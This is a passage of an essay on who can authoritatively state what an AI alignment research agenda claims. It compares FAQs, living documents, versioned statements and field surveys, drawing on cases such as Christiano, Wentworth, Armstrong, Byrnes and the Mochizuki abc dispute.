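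## Who has the authority to say what an agenda claims?

When an agenda has no canonical statement, people can disagree about what it claims before they consider whether it is true. At least five sources could settle this: the originator, the published text, the people now working on the agenda, a summariser endorsed by proponents, and the institution that funds or houses the work. A critic who refutes a sentence in a post has refuted part of the agenda if the text is authoritative, but perhaps nothing if the originator can reply that he meant something else.

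### A claim Christiano may have made

Originators know what they meant, and only they can report a change of mind they haven't written down. Wentworth told his reviewers that one of his proofs had failed, which they could not have learned from his research plan. But anyone can check the text, and unless somebody edits it, it stays the same even if its author forgets it or wishes he had written something else.

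Christiano's comments on Nguyen's summary include a case where the two may conflict. Nguyen had written that, as of April 2018, Christiano's intuition was that every corrigible AI is intent-aligned, but not the reverse. An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. In Nguyen's account, an AI is corrigible if it always leaves people in power, even when disempowering them would serve their long-term goals.

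Christiano replied that he didn't really think corrigibility implied intent alignment, "though I may well have said it". He suggested cutting the point as unimportant and listed three claims that did matter to him. If he wants his agent to be corrigible, an intent-aligned agent will try to be. If corrigibility is easy, the agent will probably succeed. And corrigibility seems to be enough for a good outcome.

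Christiano's comment is good evidence of what he believed when he wrote it, but by his own account it doesn't settle what he had said in 2018. A reader needs the original text to establish that. Nguyen quoted a passage in which Christiano imagined an AI that effectively optimises his long-term values. It would probably disempower him in the short term in order to expand faster and make him safer, so it would be aligned but not corrigible. The passage supports only the second half of what Nguyen attributed to him. A critic would need another passage to show that Christiano had claimed the first half, which he rejected.

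Even with the right passage, the critic might not have achieved much. Christiano thought the scheme could do without the implication, so refuting it would not have changed his reasons for optimism. Readers often can't tell from a text how much depends on each sentence.

### Who belongs to an agenda?

The people now working on an agenda know which assumptions their research relies on from day to day, while the originator may have moved on, as Christiano did. But outsiders first have to know who these people are. In 2018, someone asked Jan Leike, a DeepMind researcher who had helped develop recursive reward modelling, how it related to Christiano's agenda. He answered that he was "not entirely sure", and that other people seemed to struggle with the agenda too.

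Leike and his colleagues had thought amplification was quite different from their own method. But when Leike tried to say what amplification covered, he ended up including debate, recursive reward modelling and even AlphaGo, and it wasn't obvious to him what it left out. He passed the question to Christiano.

Christiano described iterated amplification as a very general framework that could use any method of amplification and any method of distillation. He wrote that recursive reward modelling fitted this framework, though he understood that Leike's team had reached it mostly independently. Debate did not appear to fit, but he and Geoffrey Irving, who worked on debate, expected that amplification and debate would either both work or both fail, so the two methods raised very similar research questions.

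Christiano was entitled to define his own term, and once he had, anyone could check whether a method fitted the definition. Using a method that fits does not make Leike a proponent of Christiano's agenda, because he could use it without sharing Christiano's hope that each step would preserve alignment. Leike was the better authority on how his team had arrived at the method, and Christiano was careful to give only his own understanding of that. Christiano also wrote that he had introduced the concept mostly as "an analysis tool rather than a flag planting exercise", and hoped he had not made it harder for others to get credit.

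A few years later, Christiano distinguished his way of working from recursive reward modelling, because that method fails in some possible situations. The two remarks are consistent if "Christiano's agenda" meant a type of training procedure in the first and a standard for judging such procedures in the second. A critic who asks whether work belongs to an agenda should therefore ask what the agenda's name refers to. Even people who clearly belong to the same agenda can disagree, as shard theorists did about inborn rewards, and then none of them can speak for the rest.

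Physicists have had a similar problem with the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, the supposedly shared view of Niels Bohr and his colleagues. In the familiar version, measurement makes a system's wave function "collapse" to a definite result, and the observer has a special role. Don Howard (2004) argues in *Who Invented the "Copenhagen Interpretation"?* that Bohr's own view was significantly different, with no collapse in his account of measurement and no privileged role for the subjective observer.

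Howard dates the unified interpretation to the mid-1950s and holds Werner Heisenberg chiefly responsible for it. Other physicists and philosophers, including David Bohm and Karl Popper, then promoted the idea for their own philosophical purposes. (Léon Rosenfeld, who worked closely with Bohr, disliked the label because it implied that there could be other interpretations.)

Few people had a better claim than Heisenberg to speak as a member of the group. But if Howard is right, someone who relied on Heisenberg's account and refuted the observer's special role would not have refuted Bohr. A member who describes a shared position decades later may be describing mainly his own. Such a description can also suit critics, since one position is easier to attack than several.

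### What would refute the natural abstraction hypothesis?

A summary that a proponent has endorsed, like Zhu's FAQ on iterated amplification, has a good claim to authority because it puts the agenda in one place and has been checked for mistakes by someone who knows it. Short summaries of an agenda's main hypothesis circulate much more widely, usually with no sign of who has approved them.

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, a forum user tested a published summary of the natural abstraction hypothesis against an imaginary game. The player moves a cursor around a grid of 36 black or white pixels and flips their colours. One system scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, while the other scores points for a white rim and a black square in the middle.

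Both systems see the same grid and have to keep their programs short. The user expected the first to develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second to develop "rim" and "middle". So systems need similar goals to share concepts, and by similar arguments they need similar senses, environments and constraints. The critic thought that adding all four conditions would bring the hypothesis dangerously close to the claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

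The commenter who replied in the most detail accepted only one of these conditions, that the systems must interact with mostly the same environment. The commenter argued that systems with different senses can still converge if they are capable enough. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. The commenter agreed that a failure to converge across different goals and constraints would count against the hypothesis, but only if the systems' situation had led them to acquire "fairly general-purpose capabilities", which the players of a 36-pixel game presumably lack.

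The commenter also explained why capable systems should converge. A system could do without natural abstractions by simulating the world in full detail, but doing so might take exponentially more computing power or data. The critic found this explanation very helpful.

Other commenters gave different accounts of the hypothesis. One thought it depended mostly on a claim about redundant information in the environment, and little on the claim that minds converge. Another took the hypothesis to be that a shared environment explains more of the similarity between minds than shared goals and perceptions do. A third thought the answer depended on whether the players' goals count as part of nature. If both systems played on the same board, each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves.

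The critic noticed that people readily agreed that many systems don't converge on the same abstractions, then moved on to another part of the hypothesis without treating this as evidence against it. The critic quoted three published statements that did predict convergence, and proposed that everyone stop using the hypothesis's name and discuss what they thought was true.

The critic had good grounds for this complaint. One of the three statements came from Wentworth's own 2021 introduction to the project. *Natural Abstraction*, the forum's reference entry, reproduces it, and Wentworth's slides contain much the same claim, that "a wide range of cognitive architectures" arrive at approximately the same concepts. So a defender cannot attribute the prediction to a careless summariser.

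A defender can say that the short statements leave out a condition about capability. Wentworth may have had it in mind from the start, or proponents may have adopted it after seeing examples like this one. Either way, the pixel game is a problem for the short statements taken literally, but not for the version with the condition. To test that version, a critic would first need to know how capable a system has to be.

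### Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture

A dispute in mathematics shows how hard it can be to simplify an argument in a way its originator accepts. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University claimed to have proved the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory open since 1985, using a large new theory of his own. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the argument with him in Kyoto in March 2018 and concluded that there was no proof.

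The disputed inequality has roughly this form:

−Q ≤ D − kQ.

Here Q is the quantity that Mochizuki wants to bound, D is a multiple of a simpler quantity, and k is the average of the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on up to some limit. If the last square is 11², k is 46, and rearranging gives Q ≤ D/45, a useful bound. Scholze and Stix (2018), in *Why abc is still a conjecture*, argue that Mochizuki's reasoning gives the inequality without the squares. Then k is 1 and Q cancels, leaving 0 ≤ D, which they call "essentially free of content".

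To show this, they made "certain radical simplifications", and they acknowledged that others might accuse them of removing the interesting mathematics. They replied that Mochizuki had agreed to some of the simplifications in Kyoto and had not convinced them that the others were illegitimate. They were also certain that restoring all the subtleties would not remove the problem.

In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)*, Mochizuki (2018) replied that a simplification can be harmless for one aspect of an idea but obscure another. He said that Scholze and Stix had treated objects that his proof keeps apart as the same, and so had found a contradiction in "a radically different argument". He also denied ever agreeing that they understood the theory's substance well.

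This was a reply to a May draft in which Scholze and Stix wrote that Mochizuki "was not able to explain" why they could not make the more drastic simplifications. In the July version, they changed this to "was not able to convince us", but kept the sentence saying he agreed that they understood the substance. A proponent's approval of a summary is therefore more useful in writing, with a note of what the summary is suitable for. Approval of a simplified version as an introduction does not make it a fair target for a refutation.

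Mochizuki's own institute later published the proof in its journal, of which he was chief editor. An institution can speak for a group when no single member can, and it can take responsibility for a text. Publication gave the proof an official text but could not make the disputed step valid, and Scholze said that his judgement had not changed. The blog post *Latest on abc* called it unheard of for a major journal to publish an important proof while experts stood by their public statements that it was flawed.

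An AI company has a different kind of authority, because it decides what its teams work on and which version of a policy is in force. If Anthropic's leaders announce that a commitment has ended, nobody else can say that it is still in force. But their announcement does not settle whether the reasoning behind the policy is sound, or what each of their researchers believes.

The mathematical dispute was still open in 2026. Project LANA aims to formalise Mochizuki's theory in Lean, and its leader, Fumiharu Kato, presented an interim report in July. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many of the project's members could not see how the disputed inequality follows from the theorem before it. Mochizuki's papers do not clearly explain why two calculations are "tautologically equivalent". The team has suspended judgement because it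 can't yet tell whether the proof has a gap or its members don't understand it well enough.

In the blog post *Various and Sundry*, Peter Woit (2026) concludes that LANA found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had said there was a problem. A commenter disagreed and quoted LANA's report. The LANA team accepts that the simplified argument fails, but does not think Mochizuki's proof depends on it. On the team's reading, Scholze and Stix compare quantities on the two sides of a link between two copies of a structure, whereas Mochizuki's inequality comes from a comparison on one side only. That comparison needs a further step, which the team calls "not manifestly false" but cannot prove.

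If LANA is right, Mochizuki had reason to object that the simplified argument was not his, and Scholze and Stix had reason to deny that the papers contained a complete proof. *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) similarly credits Mochizuki with correctly surmising that a suitable theory exists, but not with proving it. Mochizuki has also turned to Lean. His *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) treats it as a tool for communication and includes skeletal code for the disputed step.

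On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture with extensive help from Claude. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), he released the statements of the results first and said the proofs would be out soon. A new proof would establish that the conjecture is true, but not that Mochizuki's 2012 papers proved it.

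### Dividing the authority

A workable rule is that originators have the last word on what they now believe, and the dated text is the authority on what they claimed at the time. Other proponents also have the last word on their own beliefs. A summary has only the authority that a proponent has given it, and an institution has authority over its own commitments.

By this rule, Christiano can drop the implication about corrigibility at any time, and a critic who says he once claimed it needs to cite the passage. Heisenberg could say with authority what he himself thought in 1955, but Bohr's own papers are a better guide to what Bohr thought. Proponents of natural abstractions can add a condition about capability, but they should not imply that the 2021 statement included it. Mochizuki can say which argument he intended, but other mathematicians can judge from the papers whether he gave it.

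The rule also separates two replies that critics often hear. A proponent who says "I no longer believe that" accepts that the critic described the old position correctly, and the objection to that position still applies. The reply "I never claimed that" is a statement about the record, which anyone can check.

A defender of Mochizuki could object that nobody can tell what a text claims without knowing what its author meant by the words. LANA's members began their work in 2023 and still can't rule out that they have misunderstood him. Forum posts are easier to read than his papers, but they often use new terms loosely. If readers need the originator to interpret the text, the originator seems to decide what it claims after all, and could use that power to avoid any criticism.

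This objection is serious, but it only weakens the rule. Readers should treat an originator's explanation as evidence of what a passage means, and compare it with the passage and whatever else he had written by that date. If a careful reader could have found the condition there, it was part of the original claim. Otherwise, it became part of the agenda when he explained it.

That will sometimes be unfair to someone who meant the condition all along but forgot to write it down, because the record will show that he claimed more than he believed. But if his recollection alone could change the record, outsiders could not tell whether he had forgotten to write the condition down or had thought of it after reading the criticism.

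The rule helps little with claims people make only in conversation. Mochizuki and his critics agree that they met for a week in Kyoto, but their published accounts of what he accepted there are incompatible.

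## Do FAQs, living documents, versioned statements and field surveys help?

If the dated text is the authority on an agenda's past claims, critics need one they can find, date and quote. Proponents and outsiders have tried several ways of supplying it. An FAQ answers readers' recurring questions. Maintainers revise a living document in place as views change. A versioned statement stays fixed until a later version replaces it and lists what changed. In a field survey, outsiders describe many agendas at once.

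A critic can ask of any FAQ, living document, versioned statement or field survey whether the text is current, whether the proponents accept it, whether it records changes, and whether the wording will still be there next year for someone checking a quotation.

### FAQs and overviews

Anyone who has explained an agenda a few times can write an FAQ about it. It works well for correcting a known misreading, as Zhu's did for iterated amplification. But readers seldom ask about an assumption they haven't noticed, so an FAQ can easily omit the one a critic most needs to know about. Answers in the present tense also become false if the agenda changes and nobody updates them.

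*What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* is an FAQ entry about a company that the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong co-founded. According to the entry, the company plans first to keep every interpretation of the training data that fits what the system has seen, and then to choose a safe one. For example, if every lion in the training pictures is in a desert, a system might learn to recognise lions or merely sand. The entry describes the company as "currently working on" the first step, but it is undated, so a reader can't tell when that was true.

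The EA Forum's page on *Aligned AI* was last edited in May 2025, but the Armstrong article it recommends is his launch announcement from February 2022. An edit date doesn't show that anyone checked the parts of the page they left unchanged.

Longer overviews go out of date in the same way. Neel Nanda's *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape* is a Google document that he spent about 20 hours on, with comments from about 20 people. He sorts alignment research into five kinds of approach and explains the motivation for each. He has since labelled it "Partially published, the rest abandoned, extremely out of date". The draft still has placeholders for links and for the names of people he meant to thank. Nanda describes himself near the top as an intern at DeepMind and further down as having recently started work at Anthropic, so the two passages date from different times.

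The label took seconds to write and may be the document's most useful line for a critic, but it doesn't show which parts are out of date. Nanda calls the circuits agenda one of the most ambitious and exciting efforts in interpretability. Someone could quote this as his present view, although his team at Google DeepMind had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering by late 2025. His account of iterated amplification has probably aged better. In it, he warns that he is describing one specific form of the idea and that people sometimes use the name for a large family of methods.

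### Armstrong's "v0.9"

Armstrong published his "Research Agenda v0.9" in 2019, before he started the company. He wanted to combine a person's conflicting preferences into one utility function, a single scale that an AI could use to rank outcomes. An agent's behaviour alone can't reveal its preferences, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and mistakes, so he proposed looking for preferences in people's mental models.

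He started from partial preferences, which compare situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. The procedure would group similar preferences, extend them to new situations, give each a weight and add them up. Preferences about preferences could then change the weights. Suppose someone's wish for comfort has a weight of 6 and their generosity a weight of 4. If they also want to be more generous, that could raise the weight of generosity by half, to 6, the same as comfort.

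Armstrong gave at least a 10% chance that this route could produce a safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other methods. He thought the agenda had many implementation gaps but no large conceptual ones, though he added that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference could have said the same about building AI in a summer.

The version number made the agenda easy to cite. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* includes it in the title, and Armstrong discussed the same version in a September 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*.

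However, Armstrong tells readers that he periodically edits v0.9 to link to newer ideas, and he seems to have changed more than the links. One early reader quoted him as writing that standard machine learning "should already be up to" the task of extending partial preferences to all possible situations. The reader objected that nobody knows how to extend a preference for happy conscious experiences to an arbitrary physical system, which may or may not be conscious. Armstrong replied that this difficulty belonged to an earlier step, connecting mental symbols to the world, and agreed that machine learning was not yet up to it.

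The sentence in the agenda is now longer and limits the task to making full preferences out of collections of partial ones. An explanation of how algorithms might cluster them follows. This is probably closer to what Armstrong meant, but anyone who checks the reader's quotation against v0.9 will find a mismatch and may blame the reader.

Armstrong then changed direction, announcing in *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* that he would work on value extrapolation, which means extending what an AI has learned about human values to situations unlike those it was trained on. He called this necessary for alignment and almost sufficient. A reader complained that he had hinted at an exciting development without telling anyone what it was. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (September 2022) discussed, among other topics, how people misunderstood his approach.

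The opening of v0.9 does not mention this change and still describes the text as the first public draft. A newcomer who read only that version could reasonably spend a week criticising an agenda its author had put aside.

### Wentworth's yearly plans

Wentworth has published a post about his plan for alignment around the end of each year since 2021. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) explains the plan from the beginning. The 2024 and 2025 posts are updates to it, and in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) he directs anyone who wants to argue about the plan to the 2023 version. Critics can therefore respond to the version he chose and check the two later posts for changes.

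The plan is to understand agency and abstraction well enough that interpretability works and keeps working on new systems. Researchers would then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and redirect the AI's own problem-solving towards it.

Wentworth had aimed at human values, but in his 2022 update he decided that the best alignment target was an empirical question that depended on which candidates an AI could naturally express in its internal language. The candidates included human values, corrigibility and doing what people mean. In 2024 he largely gave up hope that the field would soon settle on a shared approach, and put the probability of a good outcome below 50%. He also called three to four months of work on an image editor a pretty major mistake.

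By the end of 2025 his main focus had moved on from natural latents. He considered them a major foothold and listed what they leave open. They indicate which information a high-level description needs, but not how to represent it or what laws connect the variables. He also didn't know how to reconstruct a plausible small region of a system from the high-level summary. Two years earlier, reviewers had to meet with him to find out which parts of the theory he considered finished.

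Readers have used the series to compare Wentworth's statements over time. In the update *The Plan* (2022), he reported that an attempt to calculate certain abstractions inside an image-generating network had "worked quite well". Two years later he wrote that a similar project had not worked very well. When a reader asked about the difference, he answered that the degree of success had been about the same, but the earlier network only drew handwritten digits, and in 2024 he had wanted to make specific edits such as moving one person's head. Neither post alone shows that his standard had risen while his results stayed about the same.

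The series also shows which earlier claims he does not revisit. In late 2024 his median guess was that the excitement about OpenAI's new reasoning models was very overblown. If so, he thought, another AI winter was likely within a year or so. Instead, AI kept advancing quickly. His 2025 update revisits neither that forecast nor his 2024 estimate that he and Lorell needed to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. A commenter told him that his progress did not look like much next to what he had said in 2024.

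Someone else disputed one line of the 2025 post, in which Wentworth wrote that singular learning theory, or something like it, is probably a necessary tool for understanding what networks learn. The commenter objected that the basic theory describes a learner that considers every possible setting of a network at once, whereas real training moves between neighbouring settings. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place. By the commenter's rough estimate, training would need about e^(1000c) steps to find it, where c depends on the training method. If the network can learn the solution in useful chunks of at most 50 parts, the estimate falls to about e^(50c). If c is 0.1, the two estimates are roughly 10⁴³ steps and 150 steps.

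A research agenda should attract this sort of criticism, because it concerns a claim the proponent is making now. A yearly post can still be almost twelve months out of date, and a reader who wants the whole position has to combine three posts.

### Byrnes's revised series

Steve Byrnes separates his long argument from his current plans. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a 15-post series he began in 2022, is about how people could safely use an AI that learns and thinks like the human brain. He argues that such an AI, like the brain, would have a slot for a reward function, and that nobody yet knows what to put in it.

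Byrnes revises the posts in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* in place. A notice at the top of a copy of the opening post, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, gives July 2024 as the date of his last revision and directs readers to a list of changes at the bottom. The comments under one post also include the old and new wording of an edit. Anyone who needs a fixed text can cite a preprint of the series, which has at least two numbered versions.

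Byrnes went through the whole series again about 18 months later and announced the result in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, with highlights from the list of changes. Some additions answer objections that hardly existed when he started. In 2022 he took it as obvious that an AI that finds clever solutions will also find loopholes in its instructions. Then chatbots appeared that mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way, and many people concluded that the problem was solved. He added a reply saying he thinks chatbots get this behaviour from imitating people, and that an AI able to work things out far beyond what people already know would have to learn differently.

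He also added four doubts about relying on interpretability for brain-like AI:

- some learned habits, like those of a charismatic salesperson, may be too hard to describe;
- there could be millions of items to examine;
- the system would keep changing as it ran;
- a developer who kept stopping it for inspection would lose to a less careful competitor.

A critic who knew the July 2024 text can go straight to these arguments. The highlights are less helpful about what Byrnes has withdrawn. For instance, he reports that he rewrote his discussion of instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same things, such as resources, but a reader has to compare the two texts to learn which of the old claims remain.

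Byrnes writes a yearly review of his current work. *My AGI safety research* (2024) describes his attempt to work out how the brain produces human social instincts and what he expected to do in 2025. He admits that he skipped the previous year's review. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he writes that the main danger he is working on is the same as in 2019, when he was blogging about AI as a hobby. That one sentence makes six years of older posts safer for critics to use.

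| Statement | First date | Last known update | Changes listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9" | 2019 | Undated edits | No list at the top, only a general warning |
| Wentworth's yearly plans | 2021 | End of 2025 | Partly, in the text of each update |
| Byrnes's series | 2022 | January 2026 | Yes, under each post |
| Byrnes's yearly reviews | 2022 | End of 2025 | Partly, and he skipped a year |

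### Three years of shallow reviews

Most agendas have nobody like Byrnes, so newcomers depend on surveys. Arb's survey started in 2023 as an index of links to every active agenda Arb had heard of. Arb wanted people to be able to look up what had happened to an idea they once heard about at a conference, including whether its proponents had abandoned or renamed it. Arb guessed that the post contained more than ten inaccurate claims and encouraged readers to report them.

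The survey had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* took about an hour per entry, half as long as the next year's. It started from the previous list and added a pass through every Alignment Forum post, a review of the top 100 by novelty and readers' votes, and searches of arXiv and machine-learning conferences. It used only public information and left out research that had no manifesto, which was practical but excluded the agendas whose claims are hardest to find elsewhere.

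The 2023 edition of the survey included Byrnes's agenda under the heading "Social-instinct AGI", but the 2024 edition left it out. He pointed this out in a comment and linked to his latest yearly review, and the editors put the heading back. An author who hadn't read the post, or who disliked asking for attention, would have been left out. Another researcher, Alex Altair, sent corrections to his entry, which used an old name for his group, put its size at 1 to 10 people when the average for the year was 2, and wrongly credited it with addressing a particular problem. The editors made the changes.

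Some errors return after readers correct them. In 2023 the survey listed a comment by Nate Soares as a critique of one agenda, and a reader explained that Soares had only been trying to summarise the idea. In 2024 the survey listed the same comment as a critique of a related agenda, and the reader posted the same correction.

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety is generally weak on critiques. In 2024 its editors found none for five of the entries on interpretability and learning, including those on causal abstraction and EleutherAI's interpretability work, but they listed seven for the entry on reverse-engineering models. An entry may list no critiques because the agenda is sound, because nobody has looked at it closely, or because the editors missed something in an hour's search. For the 2025 edition they searched forum links and academic citations, among other sources. Describing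 their methods on the review's website, they concede that technical critiques are rare and that their coverage is "likely severely lacking".

Comparing editions is a rough way to follow an agenda over time. Natural abstractions has had a heading in all three. Shard theory had one in 2023, became "(Descendents of) shard theory" in 2024, and had none among the active agendas of 2025. Task decomposition, the family of methods that includes iterated amplification, had a heading in only the first two editions. These changes fit what is known about both agendas.

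But the editors also rearranged the categories each year, so a missing heading may only mean that they merged it into another. The numbers are also hard to compare. The estimate of people working full time on iterative alignment went from "1000+" in 2024 to more than 500 in 2025, almost certainly not because hundreds of researchers quit.

Outsiders and proponents may also disagree about whether an agenda is still active. The 2024 edition originally listed OpenAI's Superalignment project, which aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. A reader objected that OpenAI had dissolved the team and that its leaders had left. A contributor to the survey replied that related work continued elsewhere in OpenAI and in the wider field. Both had the facts right, but the reader took "agenda" to mean the team, while the contributor took it to mean the idea.

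In 2025 Arb's staff tried to automate part of the work. They asked a language model to revise the list of agendas to fit the papers they had collected, but the results "weren't very good". They also had models filter the links and assign them to agendas, one simple task at a time. The models systematically left out relevant work, so the staff went through the links again by hand. The trial was informal, and models have improved so much since then that it is weak evidence of what they can do now. A proponent would still have to confirm whatever a model wrote.

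The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers work up to 30 November 2025, and Arb was then considering a survey that would update continuously. Frequent updates can introduce inconsistencies, and the website already has one. Arb reports in one place that the review includes about 700 of more than 2,000 links, and in another that it includes 800 of more than 3,000, presumably because someone updated only one of the counts.

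### A directory that researchers would keep themselves

Readers of the 2023 survey suggested several ways to let proponents describe their own work. In the most detailed proposal, researchers would write agendas of one to five pages, and somebody would collect them in a directory. Each agenda would be a Google document owned by a researcher working on it, and anyone could suggest changes. A maintainer would periodically remind owners to update their documents and would give neglected ones to someone else.

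This plan addresses the right problem. An owner can say what the agenda now claims without an hour of research, and the reminders make it less likely that updates will stop when the owner gets busy. The plan would also take little of anyone's time. Arb spent two hours on each of about 70 agendas, or about 140 hours in total. One researcher who had written opinionated accounts of other people's agendas reported that each took about 100 hours, just to state the disagreement clearly. At that rate, 70 agendas would take 7,000 hours, or more than three years of one person's full-time work. If every owner spent one day a year on a page, the total would be 70 days a year.

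As described, though, the directory would not give critics a fixed text. Google shows a document's revision history only to people who can edit it, so an outsider could not check earlier versions of a page. Another commenter pointed out that LessWrong already had a wiki with public edit histories, which would solve this. The remaining difficulty was getting people to notice the pages.

The proposer offered to help, and might have tried to build the directory if nobody else did, but would not take responsibility for it. Someone replied that they had already made a site that did this, but it isn't clear which of the suggestions they meant. Two years later Arb listed 18 related efforts to map the field, including reading lists, literature reviews and cards describing organisations. None is recognisably a directory of short agendas that researchers maintain themselves, so the directory was probably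 never built. Arb's own site comes closest, with a page for each agenda. Its page on *Natural abstractions* lists names, an estimate of 1 to 10 full-time researchers, and recent papers by Wentworth and several other groups, but Arb writes the page, not the researchers.

### What internet standards and medicine do differently

Engineers have dealt with a similar problem since 1969 through the Request for Comments (RFC) series, which includes the internet's technical standards. Once the series editor publishes an RFC, its text never changes. Readers report errors in a separate list. To revise a standard, engineers write a new RFC with its own number. The new RFC lists the ones it updates or makes obsolete, and the index marks those as updated or obsolete. A standard that people should no longer use but that has no successor can get the status "Historic".

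For example, RFC 2616 defined a version of HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, in 1999. Six RFCs replaced it in 2014, and newer ones replaced those in 2022. A critic today can still quote RFC 2616 exactly, and anyone who looks it up in the RFC index will see that it is obsolete.

Under this system, Christiano could have left his 2018 sequence unchanged and added a line above it linking to whatever came later, or the word "historic" if nothing did. Armstrong could have published his improved sentence about machine learning in a v0.91, and the early reader's quotation would still match v0.9. But the RFC series has a paid editor, and engineers have a strong reason to agree on the current text because their machines have to work together. Alignment researchers can work for years without agreeing on what an agenda claims.

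Medicine, by contrast, tries to keep some texts permanently up to date. A systematic review collects all the studies that bear on a question, using a search that its authors describe in advance. In a living systematic review, they repeat the search on a schedule, perhaps every month, and add new evidence as it appears. Good ones report the date of the last search even if it found nothing, so readers can tell whether the text is unchanged because there was no new evidence or because nobody has checked. Wentworth does something like this when he writes that his plan "hasn't changed too much", and so does Byrnes with his sentence about 2019.

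A research agenda would be harder to keep up to date in this way. Medical reviewers can search databases for new trials, but no database records when a researcher stops believing something. Regular updates also require people and money for as long as the review lasts, and most alignment researchers could not promise that for a page about their own ideas.

| Format | Is it current? | Do proponents accept it? | Does it record changes? | Is there a fixed text? |
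|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAQ | When new | Only if someone asks them | Rarely | Rarely |
| Living document | While someone maintains it | Yes, if they keep it themselves | Only with a list of changes | Only with saved copies |
| Yearly statement | Up to a year behind | Yes | Partly | Yes, unless the author edits it |
| Field survey | Up to a year behind | Varies by entry | Partly, between editions | No, editors correct it in place |
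| RFC | The index shows what is obsolete | Yes, for standards | Yes | Yes |

Byrnes passes more of these tests than anyone else here because he combines three formats: a living document with a changelog, numbered versions for citation, and a short yearly note on what he is doing. Wentworth gets most of the same benefit with less work by writing one new post a year and leaving the old ones unchanged.

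Both can decide alone what their agendas claim, which makes this much easier, but shard theory belonged to a team whose members did not always agree. A yearly template would not have supplied what Turner never wrote up, although he could have used it to say that he had stopped. For a leaderless agenda like iterative alignment, an outsider's entry may be the best statement anyone can write. In 2024 the survey's editors labelled their account of its reasoning "imputed", so critics at least know that no proponent has agreed to it.

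## Must proponents keep a current statement, and what may critics do without one?

A dated, numbered statement makes a critic's work easier, but writing one usually takes a researcher's time away from other work. Whether proponents ought to write one depends partly on how much time it would save everyone else.

### What a statement costs and what it saves

In a comment under Arb's *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), the researcher who estimated that each written critique took about 100 hours did not say how much of that time went on working out what the agenda claimed. Suppose it was 60 hours, and that a good statement would have cut this to 10, saving each critic 50 hours. Suppose also that the author needs 80 hours to write the statement and 20 hours a year to keep it up to date for three years, or 140 hours in all. Two critics would save 100 hours between them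 and three would save 150, so the statement would save more time than it takes once three critics use it.

An hour of the author's time may be worth more than an hour of a critic's, for instance if very few people can do the author's research. If it counts three times as much, the statement takes the equivalent of 420 critics' hours and must help at least nine critics to save time overall (420/50 = 8.4). Iterated amplification probably had more than nine readers who went to that much trouble, but most agendas probably have fewer than three.

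The calculation leaves out the time that newcomers and funders spend finding out what an agenda claims, and the time that proponents spend correcting misreadings. But a clear text may attract few readers. In a 2022 forum comment, a researcher complained that almost nobody in the effective altruism community discussed their agent design, although they could prove that the agent wouldn't try to kill everyone if one parameter was high enough. The 100-hour estimate is also three years old. Language models can't find claims that nobody wrote down, but they can now do much of the reading, so reconstruction may take well under 60 hours today.

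Even when a statement saves time overall, its author does the work and other people get most of the benefit. A funder could correct this imbalance by paying the author in advance. Soares paid $3,000 for Chan's summary of shard theory, but only after it was written, and Chan was an outsider.

### The case against a duty to write one

A researcher still working on a problem may change their mind every week, so a statement could be out of date before anyone reads it. Whole agendas also come and go, and according to the 2023 survey, the set of active ones had "changed completely" in five years.

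Most weekly changes, however, concern details such as which experiment to run next. The problem an agenda addresses and the assumptions behind it usually last longer, as Byrnes's did. Rapid change is also a reason to keep people informed, because they will otherwise spend time on ideas that their proponents have given up. According to the same survey, researchers had no common knowledge of what others had abandoned, or why. Someone whose basic assumptions change every month can't write a useful list of claims, but can say in one sentence that the work is exploratory.

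Writing also takes time away from research. The 140 hours in the example are three and a half weeks of full-time work, and Turner burned out before he got past the introductory material. Wentworth's argument against formalising too early also applies to polished prose.

This objection is strong against a long statement but much weaker against a single dated page that lists the main claims and what the author has dropped. Suppose the page takes 10 hours to write and 2 hours a year to maintain for three years, and saves each critic only 20 hours. The author spends 16 hours in total, so the page saves time overall even if only one critic uses it. If the author's time counts three times as much as a critic's, three critics must use it (48/20 = 2.4). Some people find explaining much harder than others do, and even a page may take them far longer than 10 hours.

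Another worry is that judging agendas by their statements could skew which research gets done. In a discussion of how to review alignment posts, one researcher warned against "excessive selection pressure towards paths that are clear and simply justified". If funders reward tidy statements, researchers may choose problems that are easy to explain, and an idea that is right for reasons nobody can yet put into words may be neglected.

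The same researcher thought early review was still useful when an agenda rests on specific assumptions and arguments. If it rests on a hunch, the proponent can say so, and a funder who likes the hunch can support it on that basis. But funders may not reward this candour, so the objection still has some force.

Requiring all proponents to maintain a full statement would be too demanding. It is easier to defend a duty that depends on what they ask of others. Proponents who seek money, recruits or public trust in an AI system are asking people to rely on the agenda's claims, so they should be able to list those claims on a page. Proponents who ask for nothing need not keep their notes in order. In either case, proponents who have not published a change of mind cannot fairly blame critics for missing it.

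### Soares and the "hard bits"

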